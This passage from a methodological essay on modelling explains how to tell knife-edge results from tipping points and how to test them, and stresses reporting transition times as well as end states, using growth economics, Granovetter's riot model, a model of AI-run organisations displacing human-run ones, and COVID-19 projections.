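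Suppose the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time and the scientists are trying to determine whether its success rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. In a batch of 1,000 trials, failures outnumber successes about 46% of the time. About a quarter of batches have 490 or fewer successes, and a batch with 490 lowers a scientist's belief in the new method from 51% to 49%, so she stops testing it. If all the scientists see each other's results, a run of bad luck can make them all give up at once, and then no further evidence about the new method arrives. In a ring, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, the effect of bad luck spreads more slowly and someone is more likely to keep testing, but a sparse network takes longer to agree.

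Zollman connected the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomachs it examined, and researchers largely neglected the bacterial explanation until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right.

The finding seemed to have the kind of support that Weisberg and Reisman value. Houkes and colleagues point out that other researchers had obtained similar results with a different type of simulation, in which agents search a landscape of possible solutions for the highest point. The common structure seems to be that a group that shares everything can settle on one option before exploring the others.

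Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor then ran Zollman's model over a wider range of parameters for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Sparse networks were more reliable only when learning was hard, with few scientists, small batches of trials and a tiny difference between the methods. Otherwise, dense networks were about as reliable and reached the answer faster.

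The number of trials needed explains much of this. To cut the chance of a misleading overall result to 2.5%, a community needs about 960,000 trials if the new method succeeds 50.1% of the time, but only about 9,600 if it succeeds 51% of the time. Ten scientists who each run 1,000 trials could gather the smaller number in a single round, so a run of bad luck has little time to mislead them.

Changes to the models' structure narrowed the finding further. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues built a simulation in which scientists exchange arguments and counterarguments, and it did not reproduce Zollman's result. They traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed Zollman's model so that scientists didn't abandon a theory as soon as the evidence turned against it, and used the results to specify which kinds of research his conclusion applies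 to.

Agreement between the two types of simulation had therefore revealed little about how often the effect occurs, because both had the same tendency to settle too early. The tests that failed were more informative. A research funder that wanted to limit communication between laboratories would now have to show that its field has few researchers, weak evidence and scientists who give up on ideas quickly.

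## Telling a knife-edge result from a tipping point

Zollman's finding about scientific communities holds in a range of conditions, though narrower than people first thought. Knife-edge results, such as total human loss in the two-type model, hold only at one exact value. People easily confuse them with tipping points, thresholds at which a small change moves a system to a different lasting state, because in both cases a tiny difference in the inputs produces a huge difference in the outcome. A modeller can tell them apart by changing the model slightly, which shifts a tipping point a little but makes a knife-edge result disappear.

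### Harrod, Domar and Solow

The best-known knife-edge comes from growth economics. Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 independently developed similar models, which economists later merged. In the merged model, each unit of output requires fixed amounts of capital and labour. If people save 12% of output, and producing one unit of output a year takes four units of capital, savings enlarge the capital stock by 12/4 = 3% a year. Harrod called this the warranted rate of growth.

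The labour force grows at its own rate, called the natural rate. If that rate is 4%, jobs fall behind workers by about 1% a year, and after 20 years about 18% of the labour force has no equipment to work with. If the natural rate is 2%, machines stand idle instead. Only a natural rate of exactly 3% avoids both problems.

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow traced this conclusion to the assumption of fixed proportions. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and thought crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. In the long run, firms can use more or less labour with each machine, so the ratio of capital to output can change. In one of his examples, this ratio settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate of the labour force. With the numbers above, it is three when the labour force grows at 4% and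 six when it grows at 2%. The warranted rate moves until it equals the natural rate, so the knife-edge disappears.

Solow also considered firms that can substitute between capital and labour only within limits. If they can use anywhere from three to six units of capital per unit of output, everyone stays employed at any labour-force growth rate between 2% and 4%. This range replaces the single growth rate, and it is wider when firms can substitute more freely.

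The same paper contains a tipping point. Solow drew an economy in which capital per worker settles at one of two levels, depending on whether it starts above or below a third, unstable level. Slightly changing the shape of his curves would move the three levels but not remove any of them.

Solow's argument doesn't address part of Harrod's worry. In a history of growth economics, Boianovsky and Hoover point out that Solow's model assumes continuous full employment, so whatever people plan to save becomes investment. Harrod had also worried that disappointing sales would lead firms to invest less, which would depress sales further, and a model that assumes full employment can't show whether that happens.

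### The linearity critique

Later growth models have knife-edges of their own. To produce steady exponential growth they need an equation of the form

dX/dt = αX^φ

with φ exactly equal to 1, where X might be the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. The economist Charles Jones argued that nobody has any reason to expect exactly 1, an objection known as the linearity critique. Suppose X grows at 2% a year today. If φ is 0.99, the growth rate is 1.96% after a century and 1% after 5,000 years, and it keeps falling towards zero. If φ is 1.01, the rate is 2.04% after a century, and X becomes infinite after 5,000 years. A century of data could not separate these cases.

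Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, proved that any model whose path must follow a formula chosen in advance, whether exponential, logistic or something else, needs at least one knife-edge condition. He defines a condition as a knife-edge if the set of parameter values that satisfy it has an empty interior, meaning that every value in the set has values arbitrarily close to it that are outside the set. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has an empty interior, unlike a filled circle. He proved the result by taking a path that solves the model's equations and adding a constant to one of the equations. However small the constant is, the path no longer solves the new equations.

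That proof only requires the path to stop matching the formula exactly, and the new path may stay close to the old one for centuries. But Growiec's other theorems show that for any model that predicts unlimited growth, a modeller can find an extra term that completely changes the long-run behaviour, however small its coefficient. Because this is true of every such model, a knife-edge alone is no reason to prefer one over another. Growiec suggests looking for the condition that is most plausible empirically, and thinks some models of growth through research meet theirs at least approximately.

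Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, defend models in which research sustains growth without a growing population. Solow said of an earlier version of such models that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns. Dalgaard and Kreiner reply that the growth rate of knowledge only has to approach some positive constant as knowledge accumulates. In their example, researchers combine existing knowledge with labour, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Growth continues forever with a constant population if the elasticity is above 1, but needs a growing population if it is below 1. The formula most economists used sets it at exactly 1.

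The reply shows that a convenient formula can make an outcome look more special than it is. But the knife-edge remains, because Dalgaard and Kreiner's formula assumes that doubling both knowledge and research labour exactly doubles the flow of new ideas. If the flow rose by slightly less, growth with a constant population would eventually fade even with an elasticity above 1.

A model with a knife-edge result can therefore still support claims that don't depend on the parameter's exact value. In the earlier two-type example, human-run organisations fall from 90% of activity to 55% in a century without re-entry, and to 58% if m is 0.1%. The model without re-entry is good enough for a claim about the next hundred years, but not for the claim that the human-run share eventually falls to zero.

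### Granovetter's riot

A famous example from sociology contains both a knife-edge result and a tipping point. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

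The riot of all 100 is a knife-edge result. At every step there are just enough rioters to bring in the next person, so a gap anywhere in the sequence stops the riot. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which thresholds have this even spread. He calculated that 37% of the crowds would have nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% would have exactly one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter.

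Granovetter's other example is a tipping point. Thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, and he varied the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just past 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. The jump doesn't depend on the mean being exactly 25. By the same calculation for a large crowd, the jump comes at a standard deviation of about 9.1 if the mean is 20, and about 15.7 if the mean is 30.

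In both examples, the average threshold is a poor predictor of what the crowd will do. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, give a smaller example with ten people. If their thresholds run from 0 to 9, one person at each, all ten act. If five have threshold 0 and five have threshold 9, only five act, although the average is 4.5 both times.

### Which thresholds survive a change to the equations

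Mathematicians call a model structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the number and kinds of its equilibria unchanged. A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the number or kind changes. Some bifurcations survive small changes to the equations, and others exist only because some term is exactly zero or two sides are exactly symmetrical.

The most common tipping point that survives small changes to a model is the fold, at which a stable equilibrium and an unstable one move together, meet and vanish. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, a cumulative curve shows the fraction of people whose thresholds lie at or below each level of participation. The crowd settles where this curve crosses the diagonal, the line on which the fraction equals the level. At a standard deviation of 12.2 the curve just touches the diagonal, and above that the low crossing is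 gone. If the curve shifts slightly, it still touches the diagonal, but at a slightly different standard deviation.

A transcritical bifurcation is more delicate. Two equilibria cross and exchange stability, which can happen only if one of them stays fixed as the parameter changes. For example, in simple epidemic models, zero infections is always an equilibrium, and it becomes unstable when each case infects more than one other person on average. A small, constant inflow of infected travellers removes that equilibrium and turns the sharp threshold into a steep but smooth rise in infections. The bifurcation persists only under changes to the model that keep imported cases at exactly zero, so anyone who relies on it has to justify that assumption.

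Omelchenko (2026), in *Below-threshold Bistability and Implementation Lag in a Simplex Model*, shows how a modeller can check whether a result depends on symmetry. The model divides voters into left-radical, right-radical, centrist and alienated groups. In a baseline that treats left and right identically, a state without radical voters and a state with many can both be stable, and the second appears at a fold. Omelchenko proves that the two states still coexist when the baseline changes slightly, and finds numerically that they also coexist under moderate differences between left and right. The mechanism therefore doesn't need exact symmetry. Nobody has fitted the model to data, however, so it gives no evidence that any electorate behaves this way.

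### The fold in the two-type model

With k at zero, even a small re-entry rate m removes the two-type model's jump at g = b. The human share then settles at m/(g − b), or at 100% if the gap g − b is smaller than m. If m is 0.1%, humans end with 10% of activity when the gap is 1%, and with half when it is 0.2%. The share changes steeply but continuously with the gap, so the jump, like exact extinction, is a knife-edge result.

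The version in which people pay more for human control where it is common behaves differently. With the values used in the 18 versions (k at 0.16, b at 0.02 and g at 0.10), the human share is steady below 100% wherever

0.16x² − 0.08x + m = 0

The smaller solution is a stable low state, and the larger one is the threshold above which the share rises to 100%.

| Re-entry rate m | Low state | Threshold |
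|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 2.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.75% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.99% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 1.1% | none | none |

The two solutions meet in a fold at m = (g − b)²/(4k), which here is 0.01, or 1% a year, with a human share of 25%. Above that rate, the human share rises to 100% from any starting point. A lasting low state therefore exists for every m below 1%.

The return path differs from the outward one. Suppose a society is in the low state with m at 0.2%, and a government raises m to 2% by subsidising new human-run organisations. Once the human share has climbed past 47.4%, the government can end the programme and the share will keep rising, because it is above the threshold for m = 0.2%. If the programme ends earlier, the share falls back to 2.6%. This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. A society that had reached 100% would stay there even if re-entry then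 stopped altogether.

That last statement depends on a term that the model implicitly sets to zero. The model leaves out AI-run organisations that start in a fully human-run economy, so 100% is an equilibrium by construction. Suppose AI-run organisations also take over a small fraction n of human-run activity each year, whatever their growth advantage, which subtracts nx from dx/dt. With n at 0.1%, the equilibrium at exactly 100% disappears, but the fold only moves from m = 1% to m = 1.03%.

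With the same n, and m back at 0.2%, the two lasting states form a loop as g slowly rises and then falls.

| Growth advantage g | Human share while g rises | Human share while g falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 96% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The human share collapses when g passes about 15.7% and recovers only when g has fallen below about 5.5%. Without n, the collapse occurs at 18.2%, at a transcritical bifurcation. Adding n turns the bifurcation into a fold and lowers the threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The collapse occurs in both versions of the model, but a policymaker who relied on the 18.2% threshold would not expect it so early.

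### Testing an abrupt result

A modeller who finds a sudden change can run several checks before calling it a tipping point. The easiest is to make every term that equals zero slightly positive, as with m and n above. If the jump becomes a gradual slope, the zero caused it.

The next test is to add noise, because real people don't follow rules exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) did this to Granovetter's model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. People in their version usually follow their thresholds but sometimes join too early, fail to join or drop out, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew thresholds for crowds of 100 people with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, Granovetter's critical point. Without errors, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riots stalled in the rest. With errors, the riots spread to practically everyone in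 every crowd within about 25 steps.

A few errors were enough to bridge the gaps that had stopped the riots, so the stalled crowds were the fragile result. But some outcomes were still unpredictable. Outcomes in groups of ten remained almost as scattered as before, and some larger groups with higher thresholds, which never riot without errors, now rioted on some occasions but not others.

Differences between actors can also blur a threshold. Suppose an economy consists of separate industries with the same k (0.16) and b (0.02) but growth advantages ranging from 8% to 12%. Their folds lie at re-entry rates between 0.56% and 1.56%. As the re-entry rate m rises, the industries tip one after another and the human share of the whole economy climbs gradually. Each industry still has its tipping point, but a model with one average industry would wrongly predict a single national jump at 1%. If customers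 in one industry follow those in other industries, the industries may still tip together.

Changing the functional form often moves the threshold a long way. Suppose the premium for human control rises from 2% to 18% as the human share grows. The fold is at m = 1% if the premium rises in a straight line, 2.2% if it rises with the square of the share, and 0.3% if it rises with the square root. All three versions have a fold, so the claim that a tipping point exists is more robust than any claim about its location. But the tipping point still depends on the premium rising with the human share. In some of the 18 versions compared earlier, the premium falls instead, and none of those has a second lasting state.

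The next check is the width of the region in which both states exist. In the two-type model, without the term n, the region covers gaps g − b between 2√(km) and k + m, so its width is (√k − √m)². With m at 0.2%, the region is 12.6 percentage points wide if k is 0.16, but only 0.9 points wide if k is 0.02. If k is no larger than m, the region does not exist. A modeller should treat the 0.9-point region almost as a knife-edge, even though it is mathematically real, because nobody could measure the gap precisely enough to know whether an economy was inside it.

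In some models, the margin can be calculated directly. Harris and Topaz assume that once people in an institution start to behave harmfully they don't stop, and they derive an exact condition under which a shock that pushes k members into harm can't spread. For each remaining member, the k strongest influences from others must add up to less than the pressure that member can still withstand. If everyone influences everyone else with strength 1 and each can withstand pressure below 3, no two wrongdoers can start a cascade. This would still be true if influence rose by almost half, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact value.

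Finally, the modeller should raise the parameter slowly past the jump and then lower it again. If the system retraces its path, it has only one equilibrium at each parameter value and the change was merely steep. The sweep has to be slow because a model that lags behind its parameter takes a different path back even when it has only one equilibrium, and models respond especially slowly near a fold. If the gap between the two paths keeps shrinking towards zero as the sweep slows, the lag caused it.

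### An experiment on social conventions

Many models have tipping points, but controlled evidence of tipping points in human groups is scarce. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired players at random and showed them a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began to insist on a different one.

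In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the attempt failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. The largest confederate share in these groups was 21%. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the attempt succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

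Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which players use the name they have met most often in their last 12 or so interactions. The model correctly predicted about 80% of individual choices. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) reports how far the threshold moves when the model's assumptions change. With a memory of four interactions, the minority needs to be just over 10% of the group to change the convention, and with a memory of 100 it needs to be about 40%. If people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. A threshold exists in all these variants, but the 25% figure is specific to this game, and Centola and colleagues warn against treating it as universal.

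The experiment is good evidence that a small difference in the size of a minority can decide whether a convention changes. It is weaker evidence for two lasting states, because the confederates stayed to the end and nobody tested whether the new name would survive without them. It probably would have, since players lost money by deviating. The stakes were also tiny, and people have more reason to care who runs their hospital or court than what a stranger's face is called.

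In a noisy model, two states are lasting only relative to some period, which the modeller should specify. Centola and colleagues note that in the simulated version, even a small minority would win by chance if the game went on forever. Below the threshold, the old convention is dominant only for a very long time.

### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. The main one is slower recovery from small disturbances, because the pull back to equilibrium weakens near a fold. In the two-type model with k at 0.16 and g − b at 8%, a small disturbance to the low state shrinks to about a third of its size in 14 years when m is 0.2%. The same decline takes 29 years when m is 0.75% and about 160 years when m is 0.99%. In data, slow recovery appears as larger swings and a stronger correlation between one year's value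 and the next.

When m rises from 0.2% to 0.75%, the correlation between successive years rises from 0.93 to 0.97. Social data rarely cover enough years to show this rise. An estimate from 50 years of data has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the difference, and nobody has 50 years of data on AI-run organisations.

Slow recovery also occurs where no tipping point exists. In the two-type model with k at zero and m at 0.1%, suppose the gap g − b shrinks from 2% to 0.2%. The human share rises smoothly from 5% to 50%, with no jump and no second state, yet the recovery time grows from 53 years to 1,000. An analyst who took slow recovery as a sign of a fold would raise a false alarm. Larger outside shocks can also cause false alarms, because they widen the swings without bringing the system closer to a threshold.

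False alarms are most troublesome when real tipping points are rare. Suppose one monitored system in 20 is approaching a fold, and the signal goes off in 80% of those systems and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 systems, 40 alarms would be correct and 190 false, so about five in six would be wrong. The signal can also miss real tipping points. With m at 0.75%, a sudden event that raised the human share from 12.5% to 40% would carry it past the 37.5% threshold without any slowdown beforehand.

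## Separating where a model ends up from how fast it gets there

As the slow recovery near a fold shows, someone can know a model's equilibria without knowing how long it takes to reach them. The transition time, meaning how long the model takes to move from one stated condition to another, needs its own calculation and robustness test.

### The transition-time formula

With k and m at zero, the earlier formula for the odds x/(1 − x) gives the time for the human share to fall from x₀ to x₁:

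t = ln[x₀(1 − x₁) / (x₁(1 − x₀))] / (g − b)

A fall from 90% to 10% reduces the odds from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, so it takes time t = ln 81/(g − b) ≈ 4.39/(g − b).

| Gap g − b | Years from 90% to 10% | Years from 90% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 9 | 18 |
| 8% a year | 55 | 114 |
| 2% a year | 220 | 455 |

The human share approaches zero in every row. A modeller who tested only the end state would correctly call it robust to any positive gap, but a 30-year-old couldn't use that result to work out whether the change will happen in her lifetime. If the gap could be anywhere from 1% to 10% a year, the share takes between 44 and 440 years to fall to 10%.

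The time also depends on assumptions that don't affect the end state. Suppose the gap starts at 2% a year and itself grows by 10% a year as AI improves. The fall from 90% to 10% then takes 31 years instead of 220.

Multiplying g, b, k and m by the same number leaves every equilibrium unchanged and divides every transition time by that number. The end state therefore depends only on the ratios between the rates, while the speed also depends on their absolute size. Evidence that AI-run organisations grow twice as fast as human-run ones would help predict the end state but not when the model reaches it.

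### Slow passage past a fold

In the version where people pay more for human control when it is common (k = 0.16, b = 0.02, g = 0.10), the stable low-share state disappears in a fold when re-entry m reaches 1% a year. Set m at 1.01%. The equation becomes

dx/dt = (1 − x)(0.16(x − 0.25)² + 0.0001)

The right-hand side is positive at every share below 100%, so the human share always rises to 100%. At a share of 25%, however, it rises by only 0.0075 percentage points a year. A standard approximation for the delay is

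π / (0.75 × √(0.16 × 0.0001)) ≈ 1,047 years

Integrating the equation exactly confirms it. A society that starts at 10% takes 1,019 years to reach 90% and spends 739 of those years between 20% and 30%.

| Re-entry rate m | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 83 |
| 1.1% | 303 |
| 1.01% | 1,019 |
| 1.0001% | about 10,400 |

The delay scales with the inverse square root of the distance from the fold, so when the distance is 100 times smaller, the delay is roughly ten times as long.

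With m = 1.01%, the only equilibrium is a fully human-run economy, but the human share would stay near 25% for many generations before getting there. If g were 10.05% instead of 10%, the low equilibrium would return and the share would stop permanently at 23.9%. Yet starting from 10%, the share after 200 years would be 22.6% in the first case and 21.9% in the second. The forecast for the next two centuries is therefore robust to this small change in g, although the end state is not.

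The thousand-year figure also depends on nothing disturbing the society. A single event that raised the share from 25% to 35% would cut the remaining time to reach 90% from about 570 years to about 110.

### Long transients in ecology

In ecology, a long transient is a temporary state that lasts long enough to look permanent. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018) review long transients in *Transient phenomena in ecology*. The slow passage above is a type they call a ghost, because the system behaves as if a vanished equilibrium were still there. *Characterizing Long Transients in Consumer–Resource Systems With Group Defense* explains that long transients often appear when some quantity in a model is close to zero. For a ghost, that quantity is the distance from the threshold.

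Ghosts can delay bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the dryland model in *Synthetic soil crusts against green-desert transitions*, a system that has just passed the fold goes through a long bottleneck and then rapidly turns into desert. Someone observing the system during the bottleneck could easily think the vegetation had survived.

Another type of transient, the crawl-by, occurs when a system passes close to an unstable equilibrium. *Transient inconsistency between population density and fisheries yields without bycatch species extinction* distinguishes it from a ghost in that the equilibrium exists. The two-type model with k and m set to zero has such an equilibrium at a human share of 100%. If AI-run organisations start with 0.1% of activity and the gap is 2% a year, the human share takes 235 years to fall to 90% and then 220 years to fall to 10%. No parameter changes when the decline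 becomes visible. According to the University of Waterloo's account of the review, researchers have often attributed sudden ecological changes to a change in the environment, but because of long transients, an abrupt change may have no such cause.

According to the Puget Sound Institute's *Transient phenomena in ecology* (2018), a notice about the review, the review treats managing an ecosystem on the basis of long-term dynamics alone as potentially "seriously flawed." If a desirable state turns out to be transient, managers who know its cause may be able to prolong it.

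### How long the long run is in economics

Economists use "long run" loosely. A World Bank blogger looked up articles with the phrase in their titles in three development journals. In the 23 that analysed data, the median long run was 32 years, and in the microeconomic ones it ranged from 3 to 350 years.

Atkinson (1971), in *The Timescale of Economic Models* (first published in 1969), complained that economists usually knew how the variables in their growth models would change but seldom how quickly. He argued that the speed is also a prediction, so it gives economists another way to test a model. King and Rebelo (1989), in *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*, describe one of his experiments, which used a model where capital's share of income eventually falls to zero but can change as little over a hundred years as it has in real data. Stable shares therefore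 cannot show that an economy is on a balanced growth path.

Solow's growth model shows how different assumptions can control the end state and the speed. Near its end state, the model closes this fraction of the remaining gap each year:

(1 − α) × (labour-force growth + productivity growth + depreciation)

where α is capital's share of income. The saving rate determines how much capital the economy ends up with, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

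In 1963 Ryuzo Sato calculated that, after a change in the saving rate, an economy would take 30 years to adjust halfway and 100 years to adjust 90% of the way. The formula reproduces his figures. With α at one third, labour growth of 1.5%, productivity growth of 2% and no depreciation, 2.3% of the gap closes each year. If capital also wears out at 10% a year, 9% of the gap closes each year and the economy gets halfway in 8 years. Kazuo Sato raised this objection about depreciation in 1966, but he also found that adjustment is slow again if people save a fixed fraction of their income after replacing worn-out machines. This seemingly minor change in the saving assumption makes adjustment take about four times as long.

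King and Rebelo let households choose how much to save. Transitions became very fast unless households strongly resisted shifting consumption over time. The model then failed the kind of test Atkinson wanted. If catching up to the end state explained half of a sevenfold rise in output over a century, capital would have had to earn about 40% a year at the start, which it did not. Explaining Japan's growth after 1950 this way would require an interest rate there of nearly 500%. King and Rebelo concluded that this kind of transition explains little of countries' growth.

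Slow adjustment also occurs outside Solow's type of model. Gallo (2022), in *When is the long run?*, raised the growth of demand from 2.5% to 3.5% a year in two models where demand drives growth. Adjustment generally took longer than any economically meaningful period. He advises economists to pay more attention to what their models predict during the adjustment.

Similar tests are possible for models of delegation. If the gap in the two-type model were 50% a year, the ratio of AI-run to human-run activity would grow by 65% every year from the start, and a few years of data could refute that. A smaller gap, such as 2%, would be much harder to detect.

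### Limit results in models of advanced AI

Some economic models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do, describe only what happens in the limit. In *The Future of Work and Capital*, Stiefenhofer (2025) combines human labour, AI labour, ordinary capital and AI capital in one production function and concludes that human wages go to zero as AI capital grows without bound.

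His equations do not support this. In a competitive market the wage equals what an extra unit of labour adds to output. In his function this is

w = A δ L^(ρ − 1) S^(1/ρ − 1)

where A is productivity, L is human labour, δ is its weight, and S is the weighted sum of all four inputs, each raised to the power ρ. The parameter ρ sets how easily the inputs replace one another, with 1 meaning perfect substitutes. When ρ is between 0 and 1, S grows in proportion to AI capital to the power ρ, so the wage grows in proportion to AI capital to the power 1 − ρ. Stiefenhofer derives this expression and then gives its limit as zero, but it rises without limit. If ρ is 1, the wage stays constant, and if ρ is negative, the wage rises to a ceiling.

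Labour's share of output does vanish when ρ is positive. With ρ at 0.5, A at 1, equal weights and one unit of every input, the wage is 0.25 and workers receive 25% of output. Increasing AI capital to 10,000 units raises the wage to 6.4 but reduces workers' share to 1%. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is relative but not absolute disempowerment.

Even a correct limit would not show how long the transition takes. For example, AI capital reaches 10,000 times its initial level in 13 years if it doubles every year, but in 189 years if it grows by 5% a year. Stiefenhofer's companion paper, *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), includes a transition curve for what he calls human economic power, but it assumes the curve's exponential form and plots it against AI's share of labour rather than time.

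Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model people and AI systems that buy one another's services. Each agent maximises its benefit per period as the number of periods goes to infinity. With two agents, neither buys from the other in equilibrium unless doing so at least doubles what a unit of money buys, because money paid to the other agent may not come back. A buyer who considered only the next purchase would accept any improvement.

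If agent A spends a fraction p of its money on B each period, and B spends a fraction q on A, then A ends up with q/(p + q) of the money, which depends only on the ratio of p to q. The distance from that end state shrinks by a factor of 1 − p − q each period, so the speed depends on their sum. If both spend 5%, each ends up with half the money, and 90% of any initial difference is gone after 22 periods. If both spend 0.5%, they still end up with half each, but closing 90% of the difference takes 229 periods. Cai and colleagues don't specify how long a period is, so this could take weeks or centuries.

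### Korinek and Suh's paths

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, trace wages year by year. They model work as many small tasks of differing complexity and assume that technology automates increasingly complex ones. Either capital or labour can do the automated tasks, but only labour can do the rest.

Wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. If Φ is the fraction of tasks that can be automated, labour is scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ). With 90% of tasks automatable, the threshold is 9 units of capital per worker. Below it, some people compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, it falls from 1.4 at the start to 0.5.

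| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, without end | Rise steadily |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks become automatable within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks become automatable within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks become automatable quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

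The two AGI scenarios, business as usual and the bout of automation, both end with rising wages but differ in how fast they get there. Workers in the bout of automation first go through years of very low pay, so knowing only that wages rise in the long run is not enough to distinguish the two.

Whether any tasks remain for people determines where wages end up, whatever households save. If no task remains, wages collapse to 0.5. Korinek and Suh suggest that society might reserve some tasks for people, such as the work of priests and judges. If it reserved 1% of tasks forever, the wage would eventually settle at about 1,130 by their formulas. But labour would become scarce again only once capital per worker exceeded 99. If capital grew at 18% a year, the economy's long-run rate under full automation, it would take about 17 years to get there from its starting level of 4.6. Until then people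 would earn 0.5, the same as under full automation.

The speed of automation can also change the end state. When the tail of tasks never ends, wages grow forever if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year, but end up at 0.5 if it shrinks faster.

Korinek and Suh also add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. If this input has a 10% share and automation proceeds at the business-as-usual pace, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. The benign end state therefore depends on the assumption that people can accumulate every input other than labour. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the four scenarios, argues that governments should keep policy adaptable because the scenarios differ so starkly.

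### What to report

Modellers who report an end state should also report how long the transition takes, with a range, and what might change in the meantime. They should state where the transition starts and finishes, because many models approach their end state without ever reaching it. In the table at the start of this section, moving the finish from 10% to 0.1% doubles the time.

For the two-type model with k at zero, a report might read: "If g stays above b and no human-run organisation re-enters, the human share falls towards zero. The fall from 90% to 10% takes 44 years if the gap between g and b is 10% a year, and 440 years if it is 1%. Re-entry at a tenth of the gap or more would keep the long-run share at 10% or higher. We have no evidence that the gap would last that long."

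A parameter that is safe to treat as constant for 9 years may not be for 220. If each year there is a 1% chance that a law, a war or a change in taste ends the trend, a 9-year transition has a 91% chance of finishing, a 55-year one 58%, and a 220-year one 11%.

### If the change is irreversible

One objection is that the end state matters more than the speed if nobody can undo it. A permanent loss of human influence affects everyone who lives afterwards, so it may seem unimportant whether the loss takes 55 years or 220. This is a good reason not to dismiss a slow decline, but its strength depends on how much weight one gives to people in the distant future and on whether anything in the model is irreversible.

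The smooth two-type model with k and m at zero does not make the decline irreversible, because an equal gap in the other direction undoes it. Irreversibility has to come from something else, such as the closure of the last human-run organisation when nobody can found a new one. The date of that closure depends on the speed of the decline. In an economy of 1,000 equal-sized organisations, it would happen when the human-run share falls to roughly 0.1%, which the equation reaches after 114 years with a gap of 8% and 455 years with a gap of 2%.

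A society can become committed to an outcome long before reaching it. In the version of the model with two lasting states and re-entry at 0.2%, a human share below 47.4% falls towards 2.6% unless something intervenes. The fall from 45% to 10% takes 92 years. Reversing the decline would require a one-off gain of just over 2.4 percentage points at the start of that period and more than 37 at the end. For anyone worried about permanence, knowing how long a reversal will remain feasible is more useful than knowing the end state or when society will reach it.

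## How COVID-19 models held up when policy depended on them

Epidemic modellers, unlike people who model a loss of human influence, could compare their projections with death counts within weeks. Governments were also acting on those projections in 2020, so the pandemic is a useful test of how models of societal risk hold up when people rely on them in a hurry.

### Report 9 and its assumptions

In March 2020, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) projected that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die of COVID-19 if nobody did anything to slow it. The projections came from CovidSim, an agent-based model that researchers at Imperial College London had adapted from a model of pandemic influenza. CovidSim places its simulated people using census data. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third through random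 contact in the community.

Ferguson and colleagues simulated five measures: home isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine for their households, distancing for the over-70s, distancing for everyone, and closure of schools and universities. Mitigation means slowing the epidemic while immunity builds up, whereas suppression means pushing the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below 1 so that cases decline.

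Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the best mitigation package would halve deaths to about 250,000, but that peak demand for critical care beds would still be at least eight times what hospitals could provide. They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time" and might have to last 18 months or more, until a vaccine arrived.

| Assumption | Main value | Other values reported |
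|---|---|---|
| People each case infects at the start (R0) | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Share of infected people who die | 0.9% | 0.25% to 1.0% |
| Compliance with home isolation | 70% | None |
| Compliance with household quarantine | 50% | None |
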